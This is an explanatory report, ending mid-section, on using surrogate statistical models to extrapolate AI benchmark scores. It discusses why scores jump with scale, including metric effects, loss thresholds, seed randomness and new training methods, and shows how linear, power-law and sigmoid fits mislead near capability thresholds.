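# Extrapolating AI benchmark scores across capability thresholds with surrogate models

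## What is a surrogate model of AI evaluation results?

A surrogate model of AI evaluation results is a statistical model that takes little compute to run. Researchers fit it to the scores of systems they have already tested, then use it to predict scores that nobody has measured. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which developers then adapt to answer questions, write software or operate other programs. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Engineers have long used surrogates in place of slow physics simulations. AI researchers want them because evaluations are expensive and the system whose score matters most may not exist yet.

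The cost of evaluation varies widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a standardised comparison of AI agents (language models set up to work through many steps with tools), reports an average cost of $13 per evaluation on its cheapest benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the total for that leaderboard's nine benchmarks at roughly $40,000, with each configuration run only once. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one leading model once on a software-engineering benchmark cost more than $2,200. Research mathematics is more expensive still. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems with a budget of $300 per problem. One run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this test cost roughly $20,000, and all attempts together cost over $220,000.

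Studies with human participants are slow and costly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a large study of how much a model helps people do harm can take months, and they propose estimating that help from benchmark scores between studies. A model can't be measured at all before it is trained. According to *Skaling* (2026), the leading laboratories predict the performance of their largest training runs almost exclusively with simple curves that relate performance to training compute.

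### A fitted function and an error term

Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, write the standard form for physics simulators as

$$y(x) = \hat{y}(x) + \epsilon(x), \qquad \epsilon(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, v(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $y(x)$ is the true output, $\hat{y}(x)$ is the fitted function, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v(x)$. For AI evaluations, $y(x)$ is the benchmark score and $x$ is whatever the forecaster knows about the system or the test.

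The error term covers everything that affects the score but isn't in $x$. For example, two systems with the same training compute but different training data will score differently. A single system's score also varies. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites shifts of 1 to 3 points between repeated runs and of more than 5 points between different testing software. A forecast of 60% therefore means little without an estimate of its likely error, which could be 2 points or 20.

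### What goes in

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a system, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer chooses it in advance, so it is available for a system that does not exist yet. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used it to predict what score is attainable on six benchmarks. With $C$ for compute and $z = \log_{10} C$, their curve is

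$$\hat{y}(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They aimed it at the upper edge of the observed scores, so that about 98% of models at a given compute should fall on or below it. The typical score is a poor target because models with the same compute differ widely after post-training, the later tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. At $10^{24}$ FLOP the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

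The formula's floor, $y_0$, corresponds to the chance level, the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero when the system must write out its own answer. The formula's top, $y_0 + L$, corresponds to the highest score a system can reach, which is 100% in principle and less if the answer key contains mistakes. Near either end, the score stops distinguishing between systems. For example, two models may differ greatly in ability but both score 25% because they are guessing.

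Pretraining loss is a more sensitive measure. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss on a single piece is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. Small improvements lower the loss long before they change an answer from wrong to right. A surrogate that takes loss as its input can use a single scale to predict scores for models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. However, loss can be only loosely related to scores, as Zhang and colleagues point out in reviewing earlier work, and post-training changes scores in ways that pretraining loss cannot reflect.

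Forecasters can use a system's release date without the developer's cooperation, even when the system's compute is secret. They can also use dates to estimate what the best system will score next spring. But the date is only a proxy for growth in compute and improvements in data and methods, so a trend over time will continue only if those continue at a similar pace.

A surrogate model can predict an existing system's missing benchmark score from its scores on other benchmarks. With features of individual test questions, it can also predict whether the system will answer a particular question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions on them. They added a separate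 scale for how hard a question is to guess. Predictors trained on these ratings and a system's past answers predicted its successes better than predictors that used the text of the question, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The method extends to new tests more easily than to new systems, because it needs a system's past answers to make predictions about that system.

### Three uses

Surrogate models are most often used to fill in missing scores for known systems. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found only 23.3% of the possible scores. Their method first stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. It then estimates a general level for each model and each benchmark, adds the two levels, and corrects the sum using two more numbers for each model and each benchmark. Inferred numbers like these are a form of latent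 capability. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

They also predicted the scores of newly released models, using only older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. Across 27 such models, the median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The calculation counts each revealed score as an error of zero, which makes the predictions look more accurate as more scores are revealed. The new model still had to exist and take at least one test. They acknowledge that the method is also unreliable for a model with no close neighbour in the table.

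Surrogates can also help choose which test items to run. Active testing uses a model that needs little compute to choose test items for one that needs more. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a version of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to guide the evaluation of the version with 70 billion. The small model is given a few worked examples and used to predict the loss on every item in the pool. The procedure samples items with a large predicted loss more often, runs the large model on the sampled items, and reweights the results so that the average is not biased towards hard items. The estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with the same number of randomly chosen items. The method did badly in one case, which the researchers traced to wrong labels in the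 dataset.

In active testing, the "surrogate" is a small language model rather than a curve fitted to past scores. It chooses which test items the large model answers, and its mistakes are fairly harmless because a poor choice makes the estimate noisier but the large model still supplies the answers. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that relies more heavily on the small model, using its provisional scores for items the large model was never run on.

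Agent benchmarks can use a simpler rule for choosing tasks. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. The reasoning was that a task with success probability $p$ gives information about ability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 1/2$. This rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the ranking of agents.

Extrapolation is prediction for systems with more compute or more capability than any system in the data. In one small successful case, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a curve to training runs between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP, then trained a language model with eight times the largest of those budgets, and the model's loss matched the curve's prediction. Interpolation is prediction between points already measured. A forecast can do both. Zhang and colleagues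 tested curves from older models on newer ones within the range of compute that the two groups shared, so they interpolated in compute and extrapolated in time. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve came within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the attainable score at the same compute kept rising.

The rest of this report covers extrapolation. In the other two uses, real answers from the system of interest help correct the surrogate, but a system that hasn't been trained yet has no answers to correct a forecast with.

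### Two meanings of "threshold"

"Threshold" can mean a point where a small change in scale, training or time brings a large change in the score. It can also mean the level of capability at which a developer's or regulator's safety policy requires extra safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues use the second meaning when they urge regulators to set explicit values that trigger a mandatory review. The terms "score jump" and "safety threshold" distinguish the two meanings.

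Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once an AI system solves 50% of the tasks in a computer intrusion test. If four successive systems score 38%, 43%, 48% and 53%, the last one crosses the threshold without a jump in scores. If they instead score 4%, 5%, 6% and 41%, there is a large jump, but every system stays below the threshold. To forecast the crossing in the first series, a surrogate model has to extrapolate only a short distance, but it must be accurate to within a few percentage points. In the second series, the forecaster needs a reason to expect the jump.

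### Why a good fit says little about the region outside

On a test of 400 four-option questions, the score might stay at 25% however much compute is used, or it might follow the curve $25 + 70\,\sigma(3(z - 25))$, in percent, where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute in FLOP. At $10^{23}$ FLOP the second curve has reached only 25.2%, while luck in guessing moves a score by about 2 points either way. In practice, nobody could tell the two curves apart using systems at or below that size. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, however, the first predicts 25% and the second 60%. A forecaster who picks either curve is assuming its shape, and a good fit to the smaller systems is no evidence that the assumption is right.

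The usual way to check a fitted model is to hide some of the data at random and see how well the model predicts them. This does not help much with extrapolation, because the hidden points lie among the visible ones. A back-test is a fairer test because it fits the model to older or smaller systems and scores its predictions for newer or larger ones. The choice of curve matters even over short distances. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted several equations for loss to the same 400 training runs and used them to predict seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute, and some equations did substantially worse than others.

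Predictions can leave the familiar range without involving more compute. When Ndzomga predicted each agent from all the others, the best $R^2$ (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average) was 0.90. It fell to 0.65 when the agents to be predicted used a scaffold, the software around the model, that was absent from the data. The predicted order of the agents lost much less accuracy than the predicted scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted their newest models less accurately from the oldest third of their data than from the middle third.

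Some extrapolations succeed over long distances. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a curve to a set of training runs and used it to predict the loss of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. The predictions were accurate to within 1%. Loss had already followed the same law across many training runs, whereas a benchmark score that has stayed at chance throughout the data has no comparable pattern to extrapolate.

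The error term is not a reliable warning either. Collins and colleagues note that many surrogates use a constant variance, which makes the error bars as narrow far outside the data as inside it. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, gives wider error bars away from the data, but how much wider depends on how fast the modeller assumed the function can change.

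## Why do benchmark scores sometimes jump?

A benchmark score can jump for four reasons, and more than one can apply to the same benchmark. The scoring rule may hide steady progress. Models may fail a task until their pretraining loss falls below some value. A model may acquire a skill suddenly, at a moment that depends partly on chance. Or the developers may change how they train or run the model.

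*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and lists dozens of cases. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did not improve on the same problems until $10^{23}$ FLOP. On MMLU, which has four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with $3 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

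### A scoring rule can hide steady progress

Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and a partly correct answer earns nothing. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the model completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. Suppose also that steps fail 80% of the time at $10^{20}$ FLOP and that the failure rate halves with each tenfold increase in compute.

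| Training compute (FLOP) | Step failure | Step success | Score on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 80% | 20% | about 0% |
| $10^{21}$ | 40% | 60% | 0.6% |
| $10^{22}$ | 20% | 80% | 10.7% |
| $10^{23}$ | 10% | 90% | 34.9% |
| $10^{24}$ | 5% | 95% | 59.9% |
| $10^{25}$ | 2.5% | 97.5% | 77.6% |

Benchmark scores can jump even when a model improves steadily. Suppose a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and the model's failure rate on each step repeatedly halves, so its success rate per step rises from 20% to 60%, then 80%, then 90%. The rise from 20% to 60% adds less than one point to the benchmark score, while the rise from 80% to 90% adds 24 points.

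Small tests and large gaps in compute between the tested models make the curve look more abrupt than it is. A model with a true score of 0.6% has a better than even chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. If a researcher has tested models only at $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP, the rise from 0.6% to 34.9% looks like a sudden jump. In the MMLU comparison, the two groups of models differed in compute by a factor of at least 30.

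Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculated how much more scale such a rule requires before success becomes visible. If the failure rate is proportional to scale to the power $-\alpha$, then requiring $k$ correct parts multiplies the scale needed to reach a given score by about $k^{1/\alpha}$. In the example $\alpha$ is about 0.3, so requiring ten correct steps multiplies the compute needed by about 2,100 for scores near 100%. For a score of 60% the exact factor is 1,000, since a single step reaches that level at $10^{21}$ FLOP and the whole task at $10^{24}$. They also tested a small group of current language models on answers with several parts. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly.

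Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric and that the models themselves improve gradually. In one experiment, described in Quanta Magazine, they gave models addition problems and measured what share of the digits was right, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. By that measure, the models improved steadily as they grew.

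Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, and found that it improved even among small models that scored close to chance. They still thought the explanation incomplete because it does not explain why the intermediate steps themselves become better than chance, and because many of their jumps came from classification tasks, where the model makes one choice instead of completing a long chain of steps. The $p^{10}$ effect is therefore a more convincing explanation for jumps on arithmetic and other tasks with long answers than for jumps on multiple-choice exams.

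### Some tasks stay at chance until loss falls far enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether jumps on exams persist when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 language models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of the models for much longer than the rest and tested copies of these three, saved at regular intervals during training, on 12 datasets.

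When plotted against pretraining loss, the scores of models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four cover only two kinds of test, exam questions (MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese) and math word problems (GSM8K and its Chinese translation), so their shared threshold is a little less striking than it sounds.

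Accuracy on a four-option question is all-or-nothing too, so Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval analysis with two continuous metrics. One was the probability the model assigned to the right option, which also began to rise only when the loss had fallen far enough. The other was the Brier score, which is based on the difference between the probability the model assigned to each option and the ideal value, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. These differences are squared, added up for each question and averaged over all questions, so lower scores are better.

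The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four options, a model that has learned nothing about the questions gets 1.5 by always putting all its probability on option A, and 0.75 by always giving each option 25%. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models did not score that low until they had passed the loss threshold.

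Schaeffer and colleagues showed that jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappear when performance is measured with the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that only the largest model in that experiment did better than uniform guessing, but this depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the numbers. Loss on the right answer can also mislead, because the probability of wrong options may rise at the same time.

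Du and colleagues write the score above chance as a function of the loss $L$:

$$S(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the loss threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training data, loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. The score then leaves chance at the size where $L(N) = \eta$, which is

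$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

In the experiments, the score climbed gradually after the loss threshold. The threshold is a break, meaning a point where the relation between input and score changes its slope, level or form, and it need not produce a leap. The gradual climb looks like a leap when the next model tested is much larger. The formula also suggests why GPT-3 and LaMDA might improve at different amounts of compute, since models trained on different data reach a given loss at different sizes.

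*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a more artificial setting, where models had to recall a sequence from earlier in their input. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes learned to resume the sequence at a loss of about 0.065 and to continue it, once resumed, at a little over 0.1. On a related test, the smallest model improved at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did. The loss threshold differed between abilities, so no single value works for all of them.

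A forecaster also cannot apply the loss threshold of 2.2 to somebody else's models. Loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into pieces, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different training sets are not directly comparable. They could not check the threshold on other model families, because the largest model in the open Pythia family never did better than chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the developers of the LLaMA models had not released copies from earlier in training. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) add that the relation between loss and scores can fail completely when the test material differs from the training data.

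### Models can learn a skill suddenly, and partly by chance

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so a scaling curve shows only one of several possible outcomes at each point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size on an addition task and 250 on a counting task. Within each task and size, they changed only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The addition models trained on problems of up to 35 digits and were tested on problems of 40 digits.

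At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, those that mostly failed and those that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the share of successful models and their average score both rose gradually over most of the range, but the most common score changed abruptly. For example, suppose successful models score 90%, the rest score 0%, and the share of successes rises from 30% to 45% to 60% over three sizes. The average score rises from 27% to about 41% to 54%, but the most common score is 0% at the first two sizes and 90% at the third. A researcher who trained one model per size could easily report a jump at any of the three sizes, or even a fall.

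Zhao and colleagues used breakthroughness, a measure that BIG-Bench introduced. It divides the range of scores by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). Scores of 38%, 43%, 48% and 53% give a value of 3, while scores of 4%, 5%, 6% and 41% give 37. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same training recipe, scores rose abruptly with size for some seeds and almost in a straight line for others.

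Successful and failed models still formed distinct clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single piece of the answer. They found one truly sudden change when they varied the number of layers in the addition models. Successful runs first appeared at three layers and immediately formed a distinct cluster. But most runs still failed at that size, so the most common result did not jump until the models had more layers.

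Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near 0%. With 10%, some remained near 0% and others reached 25% or more, and a statistical test on the loss confirmed that the models formed more than one cluster. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around the chance level or higher. A version three times the size consistently reached that level with only 10%.

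A score near 0% on four-option questions is far below chance, so the model isn't producing valid answers. Much of this difference therefore came from learning the answer format rather than from knowing the subjects. The 80 models also shared most of their starting parameters, so the experiment is weaker evidence about independent training runs than the addition task is.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each with a different random seed, and many saved copies from each run. In one test, the model saw a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, and had to supply that digit. All ten models learned to do this at both 160 million and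 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size. In the training run they plotted, the probability of the right digit stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

The rise coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier pieces of text a model uses when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model saved just before the rise and gave 16 of its heads the patterns from the copy saved just after it. This recovered most of the improvement without further training.

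They then built tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, each bit of the output depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever the model found the right inputs for another output bit. With 32 input bits, models rarely learned the task in 10,000 training steps, except for the simplest patterns. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right inputs, the model learned the 16-bit task almost at once.

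All the Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models learn harder skills in the same way. Most of their tests also used a single prompt. The models learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different times, and a benchmark averages over many questions, so sudden learning should make its score jump only when many questions depend on the same skill. This happens when a model has to learn the multiple-choice format. Pretraining loss averages over far more material, so it can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly.

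### A new method can move scores at the same pretraining compute

Developers can also raise a score without pretraining a larger model, and reasoning models are the main recent example. According to Berti and colleagues, developers make these models by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and by letting the model search through possible solutions when it answers. A surrogate model whose only input is pretraining compute predicts the same score for a system before and after these changes.

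Catching errors can greatly raise a model's score on a long task. In the ten-step example, a model at $10^{22}$ FLOP fails 20% of its steps and scores 10.7%. If a new method helped it catch half of those errors, its score would rise to 34.9%, the same score it would reach with ten times the compute.

Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, given only a few worked examples in its input, first managed four- or five-digit addition at $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. They also report that training models to write out their intermediate results began to help with eight-digit addition at about $9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly 3,500 times less. The comparison is loose, because the models differed and a technique can help without making a model reliable, but it shows that the compute needed for a skill can depend heavily on the method.

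Some methods help only large models at first. Training on written instructions made models perform worse when their training compute was $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP or less and better when it was $10^{23}$ FLOP, although another group soon made it work in smaller models of a different design. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step worked better than ordinary prompting only at about $10^{23}$ FLOP or more. A forecaster who tests a method only on small models could therefore dismiss one that later causes a jump.

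Forecasters can make the opposite mistake of expecting progress to need a new method when scale would be enough. GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with broadly the same design, did better than chance after training with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

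These cases predate today's reasoning models, so they show that a change of method can move scores, but not how large the effect of reasoning training is. Zhang and colleagues found that the mathematics score models could attain with a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising over time, which fits the same explanation.

### How common is irregular scaling?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by how the score changed as loss fell. They called 18 of the tasks (39%) predictable. On these, the score was close to linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

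The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. In inverse scaling, better models score lower, and in nonmonotonic scaling, the score changes direction. Noisy tasks improve with a lot of scatter, and trendless tasks show no clear pattern. In breakthrough scaling, scores follow an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising steeply. Score jumps are thus only one of several reasons why a simple extrapolation fails. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a better metric would remove many of these jumps. Zhao and colleagues report that 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with high breakthroughness remained emergent in that analysis.

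A task's group can change with the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of a second project that used ten of the same tasks, and three of the ten showed clearly different patterns. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but with different shapes and different amounts of noise. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the first project and followed a clean trend in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but looked trendless in the second because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it.

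The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the results. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

The 39% figure describes one set of models, tests and measurement choices, so it is not a general rate at which benchmarks are predictable. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects may share undetected biases, and that better measurement and fitting techniques could make more tasks predictable. Still, their counterexamples show that forecasters can't assume that a clean trend in one experiment will hold in another.

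### What each cause means for extrapolation

A better metric is enough to predict a jump only if the original metric caused it. In the ten-step example, a forecaster who measures single steps at $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP sees failure rates of 80%, 40% and 20%. The failure rate halves with each tenfold increase in compute, a pattern that the ten-step scores hide. Continuing this pattern to $10^{24}$ FLOP gives a failure rate of 5%, which converts to the correct ten-step score of 59.9%.

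If the task has a loss threshold, a graded metric also stays at chance until a model's loss falls to that threshold. A forecaster may be able to predict when a larger model's loss will reach 2.2, but can learn that 2.2 is the threshold only from models that have passed it. If no model has begun to solve a task, its loss threshold is unknown unless some other signal indicates it.

If learning is partly random, forecasters have to predict both the probability that a training run acquires the skill and the score if it does. Estimating the probability takes several runs at each model size, but developers rarely train a large model more than once. Even if the probability were known exactly, the result of the next run would be uncertain. For example, if half of runs acquire the skill and score 90% while the rest score 0%, a forecast of 45% matches the average but is 45 points off for every run.

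A jump caused by a new training method, such as reasoning training, is harder to predict from older systems because the surrogate model's inputs don't include the method. Adding more models trained the old way would make the fitted curve more precise, but it wouldn't show how much the new method will add. The forecaster needs either results from systems that use the method or a separate estimate of its effect.

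It can be hard to tell which of these situations applies. On MMLU, Du and colleagues found a loss threshold that remained when they changed the metric, while Zhao and colleagues found that random differences in learning the answer format could give models with the same training different scores. Both effects could contribute to the jump that Wei and colleagues reported, and the smaller models' flat scores do not show how much each one matters.

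## What does a single smooth curve predict across a jump?

If all the data come from before a jump, a single smooth curve predicts either no jump or one whose size and position the data do not determine. If the data include the jump, the curve tends to spread it over too wide a range or wrongly level off at the latest score. Which of these errors occurs depends on the curve's formula.

### Three common formulas

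Let $C$ be training compute and $z = \log_{10} C$. The simplest surrogate is a straight line in log compute, often called a log-linear law:

$$\hat{y} = a + bz.$$

A forecaster who uses this line assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ points at every scale. A rising line has no floor or ceiling, so its predictions exceed 100% at high enough compute and fall below the chance level at low enough compute.

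A power law includes a ceiling, $A$:

$$\hat{y} = A - \frac{D}{C^{B}}.$$

The gap between the score and the ceiling is $D/C^B$, so each tenfold increase in compute $C$ multiplies it by $10^{-B}$. With $B = 0.3$, the gap roughly halves each time, and a score of 60% with a ceiling of 100% rises to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. Because each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, a curve of this kind cannot stay flat and then rise.

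A sigmoid has a floor as well as a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use the form

$$\hat{y} = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $y_0$ is the floor, $y_0 + L$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the score has made half its rise, and $B$ sets the steepness. This is the same logistic curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, written with compute in place of its logarithm. It is also called a log-sigmoid. In terms of $z$ it becomes $y_0 + L\,\sigma(\beta(z - m))$, with midpoint $m = \log_{10} C_{\text{mid}}$ and slope $\beta = B \ln 10$.

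A forecaster who chooses a sigmoid assumes a single rise whose upper half mirrors its lower half. Khatri and colleagues show that far above the midpoint, the sigmoid turns into the power law with $D = L\,C_{\text{mid}}^B$. Far below the midpoint, it is close to $y_0 + L\,(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$, which has no visible ceiling.

### Six invented scores

An invented, noise-free data set illustrates the effect of these assumptions. Six models have $z$ = 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25, and they score 25%, 25%, 25%, 25%, 45% and 65%. The underlying rule is that the score stays at the chance level of 25% until $z = 23$, then rises 20 points per unit of $z$, reaching 85% at $z = 26$. The rule must fail by $z = 27$, where it would give 105%.

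A line fitted by least squares to the first four points is flat and predicts 25% at $z = 26$, which is 60 points too low. A line fitted to all six points predicts 61% there, because its slope of about 7.4 points per unit falls between the slope of zero before the jump and the slope of 20 after it. This line also fits the existing data poorly, giving 39% at $z = 23$, where the score is 25%, and 54% at $z = 25$, where the score is 65%.

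The power law does no better. The scores rise faster as compute grows, but the power law cannot steepen, so its closest fit is the same straight line, which predicts 61%.

The sigmoid's prediction depends on whether the forecaster fixes the ceiling in advance.

| Curve fitted to all six scores | Largest error on the six scores | Prediction at $z = 26$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13.7 points | 61% |
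| Sigmoid, ceiling estimated from the data | under 0.01 points | 65% |
| Sigmoid, floor fixed at 25% and ceiling at 100% | about 5 points | 88% |

If the ceiling is fitted to the data, a very steep sigmoid centred at $z = 24$ passes almost exactly through every point. It is at its floor at 23, halfway up at 24 and at its ceiling at 25, so it predicts no progress beyond 65%. Fixing the ceiling at 100% makes the fit visibly worse but cuts the forecast error from 20 points to 3. The improvement comes from the forecaster's outside knowledge of how high scores can go. Fixing the ceiling at 100% would have been a mistake if faulty questions or the limits of the training method had capped the score at 65%.

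### Flat scores say nothing about the midpoint or the ceiling

Suppose the forecaster has only the four flat scores. The curve $25 + L\,\sigma(4(z - m))$ fits them almost perfectly for many different ceilings and midpoints.

| Ceiling | Midpoint $m$ | Score at $z = 23$ | Score at $z = 26$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 25.02% | 93.7% |
| 45% | 25 | 25.01% | 44.6% |
| 95% | 27 | 25.00% | 26.3% |

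At $z = 23$ the curves differ by at most about a hundredth of the noise from guessing on a 400-question test. Even without that noise, the scores would not determine the midpoint, because the exact best fit to four identical scores has $L = 0$, and the midpoint then has no effect on the curve.

The derivatives of the sigmoid show why. Zhang and colleagues list them as part of a method for choosing which models to evaluate. Writing the curve as $y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$, they are

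$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial y_0} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial L} = \sigma, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial a} = L\sigma(1-\sigma), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \beta} = L\sigma(1-\sigma)\,z.$$

Each derivative measures how much the predicted score changes when one parameter changes. On the flat part, $\sigma$ is close to zero, so every derivative except the floor's is also close to zero. In the table's top row, raising the ceiling by 10 points changes the score at $z = 23$ by about 0.003 points. Adding more models on the flat part would give a more precise estimate of the floor but leave the other three parameters nearly as uncertain as before.

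Early gains in the score don't reveal the ceiling. Well below the midpoint, $L$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ affect the curve only through the ratio $L/C_{\text{mid}}^B$, so an earlier midpoint can offset a lower ceiling. For example, $25 + 70\,\sigma(3(z - 25))$ and $25 + 35\,\sigma(3(z - 24.77))$ both give 25.2% at $z = 23$. At $z = 24$ they give 28.3% and 28.2%, so a forecaster still can't tell them apart when the score is 3 points above chance. At $z = 26$ they give 92% and 59%.

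Many fitting programs will still return a single midpoint and ceiling for such data. These values depend on the program's starting guess, any limits the forecaster has set, and chance variation in the scores.

### A Gaussian process falls back on its prior mean

A Gaussian process is a distribution over whole functions, which the data narrow down, so the forecaster does not have to choose a line or a sigmoid. The forecaster supplies a prior mean $\mu$, which is the expected score before seeing any data, and a covariance function that determines how similar the scores of two models should be. A standard choice is

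$$k(z, z') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(z - z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

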